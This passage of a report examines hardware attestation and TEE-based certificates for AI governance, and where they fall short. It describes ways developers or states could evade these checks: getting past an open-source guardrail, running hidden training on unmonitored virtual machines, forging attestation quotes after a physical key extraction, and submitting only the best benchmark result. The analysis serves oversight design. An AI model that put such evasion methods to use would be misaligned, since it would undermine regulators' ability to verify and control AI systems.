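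The guardrail did much worse. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. A user could therefore hold a valid proof that the guardrail had checked an answer it should have blocked. A dishonest developer can make this more likely by studying the guardrail and finding ways around it, because it has to be open source for users to recognise its hash. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

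The experiment used Amazon's isolation technology rather than Intel TDX or NVIDIA's confidential mode, but a guardrail makes the same mistakes on any processor. Similarly, Dataset D in the earlier worked example would have an equally valid hash if it contained mislabelled scans or records collected without consent.

EQTY Lab promised certificates of "authenticity and compliance" in its launch release. Hedera went further in its case study, saying regulated industries could show continuous cryptographic proof of adherence to "safety protocols and ethical guidelines". A signed record can support a claim of authenticity, but compliance also depends on whether someone correctly translated the law or guideline into a rule that a computer can test.

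A certificate still makes it easier to focus on whether the datasets, benchmarks and guardrails are good enough. If researchers discover that someone poisoned a dataset, the linked identifiers show which models trained on it. A regulator who finds a benchmark too easy can name a harder one and ask for a certificate for it. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that users insist on guardrails that have held up in research and in deliberate attempts to break them.

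### Work that leaves no record

A company could run a benchmark 20 times and send the regulator a certificate for only the best result. The certificate would be accurate, but it would not reveal the other 19 attempts. The company could also train a second model on an ordinary server that never contacts the notary.

Even an attested server can host unrecorded work. Its operator can start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out. The two virtual machines are isolated, so neither can inspect the other, and the first one's attestation remains valid whatever the second one does. Gloria Z wrote the essay during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

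If an inspector misses even a small share of a large data centre's computing, the hidden work could be enough to reach a proposed treaty limit. Gloria Z imagines 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of them, the hidden work runs at 10^17 operations per second. By this rough estimate, it reaches 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty on AI development, after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

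Parts of a single virtual machine can also go unmeasured, because the launch hash covers only what its developers chose to include. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. An attacker who controls a setting outside the hash could change how a program behaves without breaking the hash or the chip. EQTY Lab hasn't published a list of what the notary's measurements cover.

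A regulator can close part of this gap by refusing any model that lacks a certificate. A company would then gain nothing from a hidden training run unless it deployed the resulting model, whose hash would not match any certified one. The regulator could also require companies to register each benchmark run before it starts, so that they can't quietly drop unfavourable results. Neither rule helps against someone who intends to use the model in secret.

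### Linking the processor to the GPU

CENSUS, an Athens-based security company, tested the combination of chips that Verifiable Compute relies on in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). It had early access to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, but the Intel processors were one generation older than those EQTY Lab specified.

Each chip's own attestation worked as expected. Intel's combined attestation, which covers both chips in one token, did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself. Its server put a hash of its security certificate into the processor's quote. The client checked the quote and then requested the GPU's result over a connection that used the same certificate, so it could tell that the result came through the machine it had just checked.

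The test also showed that the GPU's report covers the firmware but not the driver, which loads the firmware and passes commands to the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted connection between the processor and the GPU while the GPU's report still showed no problem, so a verifier has to check the driver through the processor's attestation report. EQTY Lab hasn't explained how its product does this, or how it links the two reports.

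The 2026 draft standard by Kostal and colleagues solves only part of the problem. It includes an optional entry for whether the chips are bound together, but doesn't specify how to determine this. It covers only Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it would not apply to SCAN, where EQTY Lab developed its Blackwell version. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data directly with one another, although training large models commonly requires such sharing.

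The sample token in the draft has an overall verdict of "affirming", but it also lists the processor's security status as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories, so a reader should look beyond the verdict. The draft was still an individual submission in May 2026, and that version was due to expire on 22 November.

The problems on Google Cloud may have been temporary. CENSUS used a preview service in April 2025, and Intel's 2026 documentation describes the combined check in detail. CENSUS also concluded that isolation and attestation generally worked as intended.

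### Physical access to the server

Attestation is designed to protect against an owner who controls all of a machine's ordinary software, but an owner can also tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed a physical attack on server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that equipment costing less than $1,000 was enough to extract attestation keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status. With such a key, an attacker can sign a quote for a protected machine that doesn't exist. The affected chips include the fifth-generation Xeon processors that EQTY Lab named at the launch.

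NVIDIA's attestation failed as a result, because the GPU's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran AI workloads without any TEE protection and still passed the check. Academic designs often exclude such attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a research system that uses TDX and an H100 to attest to the properties of AI models, explicitly excludes physical attacks and GPU swapping.

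The danger for Verifiable Compute is that an attacker could use a forged quote to make a fake notary appear genuine. Nobody has demonstrated this attack against the product. A verifier who already knew the genuine notary's key would notice the new one, unless the attacker had also stolen the genuine key.

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms which processors the research covers and repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. AMD took the same position on its own chips, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Searches found no public reply from NVIDIA. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, updating existing processors cannot fix the memory encryption. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used the attack, but said software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

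The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the vendors' defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he agrees that the attacks need physical access but writes that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The equipment is also getting cheaper. In a related attack on older server memory, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium used a module that cost less than 50 euros.

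How serious this is depends on where the server is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that customers must trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware and judge its setting separately from the attestation. Physical security is fairly good at the largest providers, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, so an attacker would probably need several accomplices and would struggle to avoid leaving a trace.

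However, an ordinary Intel quote doesn't show that a server is in such a building. The engineer at Ritual explains that anyone can run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's cloud. Intel has proposed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it had not shipped when the engineer wrote.

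Until they do, a regulator needs other evidence of who holds the server. A certificate is more convincing if the AI company rents its machines from an independent provider such as SCAN than if it keeps them in its own building.

### What the timestamp adds

Hedera argues that the timestamp lets verifiers trust attestations anchored before anyone discovered a flaw. This is partly right, because someone who extracts a key in 2027 can't insert a forged manifest into the ledger's entries for 2025.

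An attacker may exploit a flaw long before anyone discloses it. Suppose an attacker extracts a key in March, uses it to sign a false manifest and anchors the manifest in April. Researchers then publish the flaw in October. The April timestamp is genuine and predates the disclosure, so a verifier who follows Hedera's rule accepts the forgery.

It is hard even to choose a cut-off date for the memory attacks. Chuang and colleagues disclosed their attack in 2025, but they note that earlier research had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000, which a government could afford but a hobbyist could not. A well-funded attacker may therefore have had the means well before the disclosure.

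Hedera's argument about patches doesn't apply here, because the weakness lasts as long as the hardware does. The timestamp is most useful when a breach has a known start date. For example, if a faulty software update introduced the flaw on 1 June, a verifier can still trust manifests anchored in May.

### Reliance on the chip makers

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs to govern AI. An attestation is credible only if the manufacturer implemented the isolation, encryption and signing correctly, and outsiders can't inspect the design or the factory. The manufacturer also creates or certifies the keys, so anyone who controls that process could in principle produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. Giving an auditor access to the factory helps the auditor, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

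In tests on Google Cloud, CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so Intel could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the chain of certificates. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but the cryptography alone doesn't rule it out.

CENSUS also tried to rebuild Intel's software from source. Its build of the component that signs quotes matched Intel's published version. Intel offered no way to rebuild and compare the TDX module, which isolates the virtual machines, so a verifier had to accept the module's hash on trust. Only the GPU's kernel module is open source in NVIDIA's system, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

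EQTY Lab's notary has the same problem on a smaller scale. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. To check what the notary does, an auditor would need its source code and a way to build an identical program from it, and EQTY Lab has published neither.

Many commercial customers can reasonably accept the risk. Intel and NVIDIA would gain little by forging a certificate for one AI company, and could lose the trust of everyone who buys their confidential computing products. Gloria Z is fairly optimistic about the longer term. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some of these designs are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But manufacturing remains opaque, and open designs for future chips don't make today's Xeons and H100s easier to inspect.

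### Customers and rival states

EQTY Lab's announcements are about companies and public bodies that need to show how their AI systems work. In that setting, the party likely to cheat is a supplier that wants to save money, for instance by skipping a test. The customer and the supplier can both trust Intel and NVIDIA, and an independent cloud provider can look after the servers.

Most of these advantages would disappear under an arms-control treaty on AI, because the suspected cheat would be a state that owns the data centre. Gloria Z notes that such a state might have access to the machines before inspectors arrive, leverage over chip makers and a large intelligence service. Physical attackers would need only the state's permission, whereas at a commercial provider they would have to break in. Intel and NVIDIA are also both American, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from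 one country would probably be unacceptable. A rival of the United States would therefore have good reason to reject their attestations.

One alternative is to check the work without relying on the chips that did it. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a first high-level architecture for doing this between parties that don't trust each other. It lists the privacy of AI users among the system's most important properties. The design is at an early stage, and the paper invites critics to find flaws in it before anyone attacks a prototype in the lab.

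Gloria Z describes how such checks could work. The operator declares each job and commits to its inputs and outputs with hashes, and all the data centre's traffic passes through a gateway. An auditor picks pieces of traffic at random. For each piece, the operator has to show that it belongs to a declared job, and someone repeats the computation to see whether the result matches.

An auditor who selects results at random needs to repeat only some of the computations. If 1% of the declared results are false and the auditor checks 500 randomly chosen results, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Gloria Z suggests repeating the computations in confidential virtual machines, which would again require some trust in the chip makers. Rival states could instead use a small group of computers that both sides have inspected and guard together.

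Repeating declared jobs can't reveal a job the operator never declared. To detect undeclared jobs, Gloria Z proposes comparing the declarations with the data centre's power use and network traffic, and setting surprise challenges that a GPU can answer in time only if it has the declared model in memory. Gloria Z says this problem has no settled design, even when inspectors know where the data centre is.
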